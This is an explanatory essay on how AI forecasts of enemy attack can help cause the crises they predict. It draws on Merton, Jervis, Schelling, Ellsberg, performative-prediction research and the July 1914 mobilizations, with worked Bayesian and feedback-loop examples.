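# How AI forecasts of military escalation can shape the crises they predict

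## What a military forecast is and how it can change what it predicts

A military forecast estimates whether an adversary will attack, where, and how soon. Intelligence officers have long made these estimates by hand, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help. Governments act on the estimates, and the adversary observes those actions.

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, are in a tense dispute and that neither has decided to attack. Software in A's headquarters puts the chance of an attack by B well above its usual level, so A's commanders put their forces on higher alert. Satellite images show A's aircraft dispersing to smaller airfields and its missile launchers leaving their garrisons. B's analysts cannot tell whether A is taking precautions or preparing to attack, so B sends out its own launchers. When images of those launchers reach A's software, it counts them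 as a sign of a coming attack. Its next forecast puts the chance of an attack even higher, and A's commanders raise the alert level again.

B's launchers are poor evidence of a plan to attack, because B would also have moved them if it were frightened, and A had frightened it. This problem arose even though no sensor failed and nobody lied. The loop requires each side to watch the other's forces and adjust its own in response. There is no public case of two AI systems running the whole loop against each other. Its parts are much older than AI, and most of the ideas that explain them come from sociology and the study of the Cold War.

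### Detecting a launch, classifying a movement, forecasting an intention

A decision-support system is software that gives commanders assessments, forecasts or options but leaves the decisions to people. It combines radar tracks, satellite images and written reports, compares present activity with past patterns, and presents the result as a map, a ranked list or a probability. Some systems include a large language model, an AI system trained on text, to answer questions and write assessments in ordinary language. Much of this speeds up indications and warning, an older practice in which analysts check for a list of signs, such as canceled leave or a call-up of reserves, that an adversary is preparing to attack.

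The tasks vary a good deal in difficulty. A missile launch is a physical event, so a second sensor can soon confirm or contradict the first. Classifying a movement is harder, since a column of trucks looks much the same on its way to an exercise as on its way to a war. But analysts can compare it with many earlier columns, and they will usually know which it was within a week or two. Forecasting intention is harder still, because it concerns a decision in the minds of a few leaders, who may not have made it yet.

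Military exercises happen every year, but wars between any given pair of rivals are rare, and there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a forecasting system has few past cases from which to learn the warning signs. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* reports a related worry of the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, that a simplified model draws attention to indicators that make sense within its own data but may be irrelevant outside it. The same article discusses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy needed to know how far the Soviet Union was willing to go and could not learn this from a count of the missiles on the island.

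Leaders also deceive, so reading a rival's private messages may not reveal its intentions. In *War and Misperception* (1988), the American political scientist Robert Jervis cites a historian's remark that Disraeli's cabinet, which greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, would have felt reassured had it seen the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. Jervis replies that a state whose rivals could read its telegrams would use them to mislead, so the rivals would stop believing them. The objection applies equally to software that reads intercepts.

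Even an honest answer about intentions may stop being true. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to stay content. The forecaster may also never learn whether the estimate was right. Jervis thinks intentions may be impossible to establish afterward, even with all the records open. If a system gives an attack a 90% chance and no attack comes, the estimate may still have been sound. Testing it would take a large number of similar crises, and there are too few.

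CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes in a policy brief that militaries should use AI for narrow questions that suit it and leave people to interpret an adversary's intent. That is sensible, but people have a poor record of judging intent. Jervis thinks that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. They think their own measures are obviously defensive, and they notice a new weapon or an occupied province more readily than a quiet withdrawal. A model trained on their assessments might well learn the same bias.

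### Forecasts that come true, or fail, because people acted on them

The sociologist Robert Merton named this loop in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes a sound bank, the Last National, in 1932. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms more depositors, and because no bank can pay everyone at once, the rumor is true by the end of the second day. The bank is fictional, according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter on the idea. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination in America, but he also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring war about.

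Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and evokes new behavior that makes the false idea come true. Later users of the term often drop the condition that the idea must be false at first. If an adversary had planned an attack all along and then carries it out, a forecast of that attack was correct rather than self-fulfilling. The two cases look alike to an outside observer, which is why Merton writes of a "reign of error" in which the prophet can cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. He contrasts this with predicting a comet's return, which does not affect its orbit.

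A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In a footnote, Merton calls this the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so much that it fails to come true. Most writers now call it a self-defeating forecast. For example, analysts warn of an attack, the defender mobilizes, and the attacker, having lost surprise, calls it off. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that a successful warning then looks like a wrong prediction and discredits the analysts who made it.

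A simple tally of hits and errors can make forecasts look more or less accurate than they were. A forecast of war counts as a hit if war follows, even though the forecast may have helped cause the war, and as a false alarm if peace follows, even though the forecast may have kept the peace. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the adversary would have done if nobody had acted on the forecast. Neither the tally nor the record engineers might later use to retrain the software contains that information.

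Withdrawals drain a bank whatever anyone intends, but a military alert leads to an attack only if the other side decides to launch one. To explain how a forecast of an attack can help cause it, we therefore have to explain why a state that did not want to fight might choose to.

### Why a precaution can look like a threat

The security dilemma is part of the answer. It arises when steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less secure. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. States have few ways to protect themselves that are as harmless. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid Germany's coast and seize its colonies. British ministers saw that the new German fleet threatened Britain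 but tended to overlook the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

Dispersed launchers are harder to destroy, which protects their owner, but they are also closer to being ready to fire.

The dilemma becomes faster and more dangerous in a crisis. A crisis is stable when neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted to do so. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in his lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, separates two temptations that arise when striking first pays. One is opportunity, where a state attacks because it expects to win by moving first. The other is preemption, where a state attacks because it fears the enemy is about to strike. Preemption can draw in even a state that wants peace. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that such a state may come to believe its only choices are to attack or be attacked. The economist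 Thomas Schelling had called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

In this account, the danger depends on how much better it is to strike first than second and on how likely each side thinks war is. The advantage of striking first depends largely on whether missiles and command posts can survive an attack. A forecast can raise the expectation of war in an afternoon, with no change in anybody's weapons, and if the advantage of striking first is large, even a modest rise may be dangerous. The same forecast is much less dangerous when forces can survive a surprise attack, because, Jervis argues, a state with such forces can wait instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

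Jervis adds a factor to these that the standard formula leaves out, the value each side places on continued peace. A government that expects to do well in peace may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage, while one that sees its position crumbling may fight for a slight advantage. He also doubts that crisis instability has often caused wars. He finds it hard to name a war that both sides, just after it began, would have undone by returning to the prewar situation. States mostly fight over territory, dominance and ideology, and a forecast that alarms both sides is likely to do the most harm where they already have such a dispute.

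### The same forecast, two opposite responses

If A believes the forecast, what should it do? Theorists offer two models of how wars begin, and their advice conflicts.

In the spiral model, each side wrongly believes that the other threatens its vital interests, although they could settle their differences. When one side makes a threat to restrain the other, the other takes fright and arms or moves forces. The first side concludes that its threat was too mild and makes another. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and is testing how far it can go. Each concession leads it to expect more. When its opponent finally stands firm, the expanding side does not believe the warning and goes too far. Jervis also calls these the World War I and World War II models, but he warns that neither war fits its model closely.

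*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, describes conciliation as safer under the spiral model and an unyielding policy as safer under the deterrence model. Suppose A's software reports a 70 percent chance that B will attack within a week. On the spiral model, A should keep its launchers in garrison, explain to B what it is doing and offer talks, because an alert would add to the fear that is driving B toward war. On the deterrence model, A should alert its forces openly and reinforce the border, because B is looking for weakness and would see restraint as a sign of it. Either choice makes matters worse if the other model is correct. The 70 percent figure does not help A choose, because the choice depends on whether B would attack from fear or from ambition, which is again a question about intention.

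The handout offers some tests for judging how risky a threat is. Threats are safest when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, because such a state sees any concession as weakness. They are riskier against a state that believes its claims are just, even if an outsider would disagree. These tests are useful to a historian with access to the archives, but a commander with a week to act would have to guess at most of the answers.

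On the spiral model, arming against a state that is not aggressive could lead to war. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, once argued that the United States would need the arms if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would lose only money if it was not. Jervis cites this argument as a typical failure to see how one's own measures look from the other side. He advises looking for policies that will not fail disastrously if the assumption behind them is wrong, combining firmness with credible reassurance, but concedes that neither governments nor scholars have quite worked out how to do this.

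Jervis also warns that a spiral of events does not prove the spiral model. Tension between the United States and Japan rose step by step through the 1930s, until the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Yet in Jervis's reading, the exchange of threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than accept that dominance. A series of alerts and counter-alerts that ends in war is equally consistent with a self-fulfilling forecast and with two governments that had understood each other correctly.

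### False alarms and misses

A warning system gives a false alarm when it warns of an attack that was not coming, and a miss occurs when it fails to warn of one that was. Every system has some threshold for issuing a warning. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Because attacks are rare, a warning system can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If a rival attacks once in twenty years, or about 1,040 weeks, a system that wrongly sounds the alarm in 5 percent of the quiet weeks will produce about 52 false alarms for the one real attack. Raising the threshold so that it errs in only 1 percent of those weeks cuts the false alarms to about ten, but makes the system more likely to miss the attack. A forecaster who always predicts peace will still be right most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a Foreign Office researcher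 who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted of having been wrong only twice. His accuracy was about 96 percent, but he missed both world wars.

Better software can reduce both errors at once if it distinguishes real preparations from routine ones more accurately. If its accuracy stays the same, making it more sensitive produces more false alarms. Betts argues that these false alarms wear down the people who receive them, so a more sensitive system ends up making them less responsive to warnings. His example is David Elazar, Israel's chief of staff, who lost credibility when an attack expected in May 1973 did not come and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right that October.

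Betts later argued in *Surprise Attack* that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, and seldom because intelligence services gave none. Some leaders wait for a warning that leaves no doubt. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war that planning around such a warning creates a false sense of security. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* mathematically models a similar choice for analysts, who can warn now or wait for better evidence while the time left to respond shrinks.

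In ordinary warning work, a false alarm wastes money, disrupts sleep and damages credibility. When a forecast can influence events, an alarm that was false when it sounded may also help bring on the attack it predicted. That is a reason to set the threshold for an alarm higher than the fear of surprise alone would suggest, especially where alerts are easy to see and striking first brings an advantage. Commanders who have learned to discount alarms are less likely to set off a spiral but more exposed to a real attack. They may not discount an alarm from software as readily as one from a colleague, because people tend to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

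## A worked model of two sides that forecast each other

In 2026 James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, described how two rival forecasting systems could drive each other toward war. He calls the output of such systems "synthetic foresight". Planners have traditionally separated forecasting, which estimates the likelihood of near-term events, from foresight, which imagines possible futures to limit the damage from surprises. Generative AI can do both at once. Johnson fears that commanders will mistake an imagined future for a forecast, especially when it comes with a percentage and an animated map.

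Johnson describes three mechanisms. Repeated simulations of nuclear war may make it seem a normal possibility, until planners build it into doctrine. Software may put a confident label on an ambiguous move, leading commanders to mistake an exercise for attack preparations. And forecasts may begin to shape what both sides do, which then appears to confirm the forecasts. He does not think any of this is inevitable, and he says well-run institutions could use the same tools to support restraint.

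He illustrates the third mechanism with a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2028. An American system gives an 82 percent probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer suggests that China may only be holding a drill, but an admiral fears another Pearl Harbor. American forces go on alert and disperse aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. China's system classifies this as preparation for an attack on the Chinese command network and puts the chance of an American strike within 48 hours at 91 percent. China mobilizes its missile brigades, and the American figure rises to 95 percent. In a second story, set in South Asia, the Indian system's first figure is 74 percent and Pakistan's figure in response is 81 percent.

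Johnson wrote these stories with help from language models, including ChatGPT, and the stories are not evidence of how likely such a crisis is. But they provide figures, and simple arithmetic can show when a rise from 82 to 95 percent would be justified.

### How much a second dispersal should count

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It is easiest with odds. The forecaster multiplies the old odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is planned than if it is not.

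Suppose again that A and B are rival states, and that A's software starts with a 5 percent chance that B is planning an attack. B then disperses some of its missiles. Suppose a state planning an attack would do this 90 percent of the time, and a peaceful state 10 percent of the time, perhaps for an exercise, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. In 1,000 such situations, B would be planning an attack in 50 and would disperse missiles in 45 of those. It would be peaceful in the other 950 and would disperse missiles in 95 of those. B is therefore planning an attack in 45 of the 140 cases with a dispersal, so the software's estimate rises to 32 percent.

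A now puts its forces on alert, and B disperses more missiles. An attacker would still do this 90 percent of the time, but a peaceful B that has seen A's alert might do it as a precaution 80 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 9 to 1.125, so the estimate should rise only from 32 to 35 percent. Software that ignores A's alert still uses the old figure of 10 percent for a peaceful B, so it multiplies the odds by 9 again and arrives at 81 percent. After a third dispersal the two estimates would be 37 and 97 percent, although both came from the same satellite images.

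The 10 percent figure correctly described how peaceful states behave when nobody is threatening them, but it stopped applying once A went on alert. A knows what its own forces are doing, so it needs no new intelligence to see that the figure should be corrected. The size of the correction is harder to determine, because nobody has a large enough sample of frightened but peaceful nuclear powers to check whether the right figure is 80 percent, or 50, or 95.

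The same method works on the Taiwan story. Moving from 82 to 95 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. If a China bent on attack would mobilize its missile brigades 90 percent of the time, a China with no such plan would have to do so only about 22 percent of the time, which is hard to believe when it has just watched American forces go on alert and move closer. With the 80 percent figure for a China with no such plan, the estimate should have risen only from 82 to 84 percent.

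The corrected forecast of 35 percent covers only the chance that B was planning an attack all along, but A's alert may also have changed B's mind. If the alert frightened one in ten otherwise peaceful adversaries into planning a strike, it would have raised the actual chance of attack to about 41 percent.

A can learn more from signs that fear alone would be unlikely to produce. In Johnson's South Asian story, an Indian analyst points out that nobody has seen Pakistan fitting warheads to its missiles. Suppose A would see an attacker fitting warheads at this stage 60 percent of the time, and a frightened but peaceful state only 10 percent of the time. Seeing no warheads fitted would lower the 35 percent estimate to 19 percent. The Indian ministers in the story have the analyst's information, but they pay more attention to the animated display.

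### When striking first starts to look better

A forecast of enemy attack can tempt a government to strike first once it exceeds what Ellsberg (1960) called the "critical risk", the expected chance of attack at which striking first and waiting look equally good. He used the term in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research organization. The critical risk equals what the government would lose by striking first divided by what it would lose by being struck first, with both losses measured against having no war.

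Suppose A would lose 60 units if it struck first, because B would retaliate with whatever survived, and 100 units if B struck first. If A expects an attack with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is 100q. Its loss from striking is 60 whatever B was planning, so striking looks better once q is above 60 percent. If B's forces could survive an attack and retaliate with most of their strength, A might lose 90 units by striking first, and the threshold would be 90 percent.

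| Forecast of attack | Estimate | Above 60%? | Above 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After B's first dispersal | 32% | No | No |
| After the second, allowing for A's alert | 35% | No | No |
| After the second, ignoring A's alert | 81% | Yes | No |
| After the third, ignoring A's alert | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| First American forecast in the Taiwan story | 82% | Yes | No |
| Chinese forecast | 91% | Yes | Yes |
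| Second American forecast | 95% | Yes | Yes |

One uncorrected forecasting error is enough to make a first strike look sensible to A if the other side's forces are vulnerable. If those forces can survive a strike, it takes another round for the same error to have this effect, so A has more time to notice it. Ellsberg warned that when an enemy's retaliatory force is very vulnerable, a strike could seem a rational response even to the ambiguous indications that any warning system produces from time to time.

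B has a threshold too, and A's precautions can raise or lower it. If dispersal makes A's missiles harder to destroy, B would lose more by striking first. If that loss rose from 60 to 80, B's threshold would rise to 80 percent. But if the alert also makes A's missiles readier to fire, B would lose more by being struck first. If that loss rose from 100 to 120, the change by itself would lower B's threshold to 50 percent. Ellsberg used this reasoning against a plan to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have done little to deter one, but they would have made an American first strike more damaging. He preferred submarines and mobile missiles.

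### Schelling's reciprocal fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether two rational adversaries could be drawn into war just by thinking about each other's fears. In the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same.

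Schelling's first attempt to model this mathematically failed. He gave each player 1 point for peace, 0.5 for a surprise attack on the other, minus 0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. Each player also had a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. He wanted to see whether these two chances would push each other up, but they did not. Instead, either both players chose to hold back or both chose to attack. If both chances were 20 percent, holding back was worth 0.64 points and attacking only 0.4, so both players held back and each one's chance of attacking stayed at 20 percent. If either chance was above 50 percent, the other player attacked in self-defense, and the first, foreseeing this, attacked too.

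This result shows that mutual suspicion need not spiral. Two calculating players who know the basic risks, and know that the other knows them, have no reason to become more afraid with each round of thought. Schelling got a spiral only when he replaced calculation with nervousness. As a nervous homeowner becomes more frightened, he becomes more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot too.

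A warning system can also make war more likely without either government deciding to start one. A government that grows more afraid of attack will usually demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and launch. Its adversary then has more reason to fear an attack and lowers its own standard of evidence, so it too becomes more likely to launch by mistake.

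In this model, each side reacts to the other's current behavior without considering how the other will react to its own. The 81 percent forecast has a similar omission.

Officials on both sides raised this danger in 1958. Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) recounts that the US Air Force had begun keeping up to a third of its bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and planned to launch them on ambiguous warnings. The bombers would fly to a set point and continue to their targets only if they received a special order. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets, unsure what these flights meant, might attack first. That month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which American bombers launched by mistake met Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and each fleet took the other as proof of an attack. Johnson's Taiwan story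 has the same loop, with software in place of the radar operators and pilots.

Later economists showed that calculating players can spiral into an arms race after all. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models governments that each know how inclined they are to arm, but not how inclined their rival is. Suppose 2 percent of governments would arm whatever happened. Governments that would arm if they saw a 2 percent chance of their rival arming then arm too. This raises the chance that any given rival will arm, so slightly less fearful governments also arm, and so on. Under some conditions an arms race becomes certain, even though hardly any government wanted one. Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can cut the chance of an arms race almost to zero if truly aggressive governments are rare enough. But they say that talk cannot be the solution when the cause is a faulty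 warning system, and that their results on talk do not carry over to decisions for war when striking first brings a large advantage.

People sometimes attack out of fear. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which up to 80 percent of participants attacked their partner for no monetary gain. In other cases, trust grew and the pair stayed at peace. In the paper's own experiment, players could buy "rockets" for one Australian dollar each, and the player with more rockets could pay to wipe out most of the other's earnings. Strikes were much rarer when players could not see each other's rockets. Since an attacker with fewer rockets destroyed only itself, concealment may have worked by making an attack riskier rather than by reducing fear. The stakes were no more than tens of dollars, but the result fits the idea that mutual observation can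 increase the danger of a confrontation as well as reduce it.

### When the alarm settles and when it grows

The back-and-forth can be reduced to a short formula. Suppose something raises A's alarm by s points. B responds by raising its own alarm by b times that amount, or bs. A responds to B with a times the new rise, adding abs to its own alarm. B responds to that, and the next addition to A's alarm is ab times the last one. The total rise is

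s + abs + (ab)²s + (ab)³s + ...

If ab is less than 1, each addition is smaller than the one before and the total settles at s/(1 - ab). If ab is 1 or more, the additions do not shrink and the total grows without limit. A probability cannot go above 100 percent, so in practice the total rises until somebody intervenes or the war starts.

Suppose the initial shock is 10 points. If each side responds with half the alarm it sees, ab is 0.25 and A's alarm eventually rises by about 13 points. If each responds with nine tenths, ab is 0.81 and the rise is about 53 points. When ab is close to 1, a small change in how strongly the two sides react can make a large difference. Only the product matters, so a calm government can offset a jumpy one. If A responds with 1.2 times the alarm it sees and B with 0.5, the product is 0.6 and A's alarm rises by 25 points.

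Schelling's warning-system model has a stability condition of the same form. An equilibrium is stable only if the product of the two sides' reactions is below 1, and one minus that product appears in the denominator of his multiplier. Wilson traces the mathematics to Schelling's training as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s, when he built models of how spending and national income adjust to each other. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* compares a stable equilibrium to a curved dish that wobbles back into place after a nudge, and an unstable one to a pencil balanced on its end. Wilson argues that stability was a feature of the model Schelling chose, and that later strategists were wrong to treat it as inherent in nuclear deterrence. Similarly, the formula here assumes, but cannot show, that two governments react in fixed proportions.

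The formula also helps explain why time matters. Suppose each side would respond with 1.2 times the alarm it sees if it acted at once, but only 0.6 times if it first made a phone call, compared the movement with a calendar of known exercises, or waited for another satellite pass. If both sides check, ab is 0.36 and a 10-point shock eventually raises A's alarm by about 16 points. If only one checks, the rise is about 36 points. If neither does, ab is 1.44, and after three exchanges A's alarm has risen by 75 points and is climbing faster with each exchange.

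The 96 hours of the first American forecast in the Taiwan story leave time for eight twelve-hour checks in a row, and the 48 hours of the Chinese one leave time for four. If each side believes it must respond within six hours, neither has time to complete even one. The forecast's deadline causes some of the harm, because commanders who believe it stop making the checks that might show it to be wrong.

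*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that faster conventional warfare could lead governments to adopt riskier launch policies, such as firing on warning of an attack. Speed also pushes people toward quick, intuitive judgment. But the article argues that states probably wouldn't accept these dangers lightly, since leaders want to keep control over escalation and armed forces want systems that work. Like Jervis, it argues that there would be less danger where states trust their forces to survive a first strike. Faster software could even give commanders more time, if they used the hours it saved for checking.

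### Accurate forecasts of a war they helped to cause

So far the software has updated its estimate during a single crisis. Engineers may also retrain it afterward on what happened. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what retraining does when predictions influence their own outcomes. Its simplest example is a bank that thinks a customer may default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

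They distinguish two goals. A model is performatively stable if it predicts the cases that result from its own use as well as any model could, so retraining it on those cases would change nothing. A model is performatively optimal if its error on the cases that result from its own use is lower than any other model's error on the cases that would result from using that other model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast to show that a stable forecast need not be optimal. In a version with illustrative numbers, the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time after a forecast of 50 percent, and each extra 10 points in the forecast adds 2 points to the true chance. A forecast of 75 percent is then stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75 percent. It is not optimal, because a forecast of about 83 percent has a lower average squared error (0.183 against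 0.188), even though it makes the true chance only about 77 percent and so is almost 7 points too high. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the world does not respond too strongly to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues write the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is the error measure's minimum curvature, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For a single probability scored by squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition is that raising the forecast by 10 points moves the true chance by less than 10 points. This is closely related to the condition that ab be less than 1.

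If the response is stronger, retraining may never settle. In another of their examples, the event is certain not to happen if the forecast probability is one half or more, and certain to happen otherwise. The forecast is self-defeating, so with retraining it swings between 1 and 0 forever.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose A goes on alert whenever the forecast reaches 60 percent. B attacks 5 percent of the time without an alert, but an alert frightens B into attacking 99 percent of the time. A forecast of 5 percent is then perfectly accurate, and so is a forecast of 99 percent. Retraining would leave either one in place. The 99 percent forecast scores better, with an average squared error of 0.010 against 0.048, because war after an alert is more certain than peace without one. Choosing a forecasting model only for its accuracy, measured after its forecasts have influenced events,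 would therefore mean choosing the one that makes war almost certain.

The 99 percent is an extreme figure, and at 90 percent the peaceful forecast would score better. Crises are also so rare that software would have little chance to learn such an effect from experience. But the example shows why a good record is weak evidence that a forecasting system is safe to act on. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical case in which methods that look for a stable model end up at the model with the greatest error, once the model's own influence is counted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability. These are the methods whose average loss over time comes to match or beat that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

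*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) raises the same problem in medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patient may do badly and the prediction will look sound.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not solve the problem either. Under the usual scoring rules, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, but *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this generally fails when the report can influence the event. In the paper's simulations, the best-scoring report was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percent. For a question with two possible answers, such as attack or no attack, scoring rules can bring the best-scoring report as close as desired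 to an honest one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a crisis usually has more than two.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) instead studies conditional forecasts. For example, A might ask for both the chance of attack if it goes on alert and the chance if it does not. In the example above, these would be 99 and 5 percent. A single forecast of 99 percent would not show that the risk depends on A's own choice, but a commander who saw both numbers would be unlikely to order the alert.

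All of this concerns one forecaster, and things can get worse with several. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several forecasters who influence the outcome they are all trying to predict. Small revisions to their models can lead them to a stable result that is also the best available, but revisions that are too large can make their predictions unstable and even mathematically chaotic. The result does not transfer directly to two rival headquarters, which predict each other rather than a common outcome, but it is a further reason to be wary of systems that make large revisions on little evidence.

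### Leaders can hold back, and adversaries can be hostile

The formula treats a and b as fixed, but they depend on decisions. A government can look at an 81 percent forecast, ask how much of it reflects its own alert, and do nothing. If B doesn't respond to A's alarm with alarm of its own, b is zero and the initial shock never grows. Leaders have good reasons to hold back, since crossing Ellsberg's threshold only makes a first strike look less bad than waiting, and both may look terrible. They can also talk to the other side or offer it something, which the model leaves out.

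The other limit is that B may really be planning an attack. Suppose years of threats and a recent ultimatum gave A good reason to start at 50 percent instead of 5. The first dispersal would raise A's estimate to 90 percent, and the second would raise it to 91, with full allowance for the effect of A's own alert. The Chinese system in the Taiwan story gave the same figure, but here A reaches it without any mistake or feedback.

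If an adversary knew that A discounted movements made after an alert, it could provoke an alert and then disguise its attack preparations as a defensive response.

Suppose A correctly forecasts a 35 percent chance that B is planning an attack. Waiting has an expected loss of 35 units, compared with 60 for striking first, so A should wait. But B would be planning an attack in 35 of every 100 such crises, and if it went ahead, A would be struck first.

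## July 1914 and May 1967, when mobilization answered mobilization

Two wars show how predictions of attack can escalate a crisis even without forecasting software. In July 1914 the great powers of Europe called up their armies one after another, each citing the others' preparations. In May 1967 a false warning that Israel was about to attack Syria led Egypt to send its army toward Israel. Leaders in both crises also had reasons to risk war besides a predicted attack, and historians still disagree about how much those reasons mattered.

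### From Russia's first measures to Germany's declaration of war

On June 28, 1914, an assassin in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The killer belonged to a secret organization that wanted to take Bosnia for Serbia. Austria-Hungary secured German support and then sent Serbia an ultimatum. In *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the historian Francis Gavin writes that any sovereign state would have found it almost impossible to accept. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28. Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia.

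To mobilize, a country called up its reservists and sent them to the frontier by train, which multiplied the strength of its army within about two weeks. Treaties already tied one country's mobilization to another's. The encyclopedia article *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (1914-1918-Online, 2014) describes an 1892 agreement under which France and Russia would both begin concentrating their forces if Germany and its allies started to mobilize.

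Russia took the first steps against a great power. On July 24 and 25 its ministers approved preliminary measures to speed up a later mobilization, and they tried to keep these measures secret. The orders began to go out at 4 p.m. on July 25, the first reports reached Berlin early the next day, and by the afternoon of July 27 German intelligence had concluded that the reports were true (Van Evera 1984).

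On July 28 Russia announced that it would mobilize the next day against Austria-Hungary alone. Its generals then told the ministers that they had no plan for a partial mobilization, and that improvising one would disrupt the railways and obstruct a general mobilization later. That left Russia to choose between mobilizing against Germany as well and backing down. It ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on July 30. Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning and ordered its own preliminary mobilization 75 minutes later. That night Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop all military measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Russia did not stop, and Germany declared war on August 1.

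### How railways and the German war plan shortened the time to decide

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Its plan, named after the former chief of staff Alfred von Schlieffen, was to send most of the army west, defeat France quickly, and then move the troops east by rail to face Russia. This could work only if Germany mobilized much faster than Russia. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited left Germany less time to defeat France.

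The plan also depended on Liège, a Belgian fortress city that controlled a railway junction. German troops had to capture it with its tunnels and bridges intact, before the Belgians could prepare their defense. The other powers could, in principle, mobilize and keep their armies behind their own borders, but German mobilization led almost immediately to an attack on a neutral country.

Generals therefore measured the danger of delay in days and hours. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, told the cabinet that once Germany began to prepare, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Van Evera estimates that governments detected most of their rivals' secret measures within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two, so moving first could gain a country two to four days at most. Many of the men in charge believed even this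 short lead could decide the war.

Some of their alarm rested on mistakes. On July 28 Joffre saw a delayed telegram from the French ambassador in Berlin and concluded that Germany had been preparing in secret for at least seven days. The German preliminary measures that Van Evera lists began only on July 29. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, feared that Germany could call up reservists quietly by sending them personal notices. In 1912, Russian intelligence had failed to notice an Austrian mobilization in Galicia, on the Russian border. Sazonov also seems to have thought that Russia could mobilize in secret. The morning after the mobilization order, the German ambassador astonished the Russian foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that announced it.

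### Moltke's forecast

The chief of Germany's general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, predicted the sequence of mobilizations before most of it had happened. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (1914), a memorandum to Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, he reasoned that if Austria-Hungary marched into Serbia, it would also face Russia and so would have to mobilize the rest of its army. That would make a clash between the two inevitable and oblige Germany to mobilize in support of Austria-Hungary. Russia would then mobilize its remaining military districts, say that Germany was attacking it, and bring in France.

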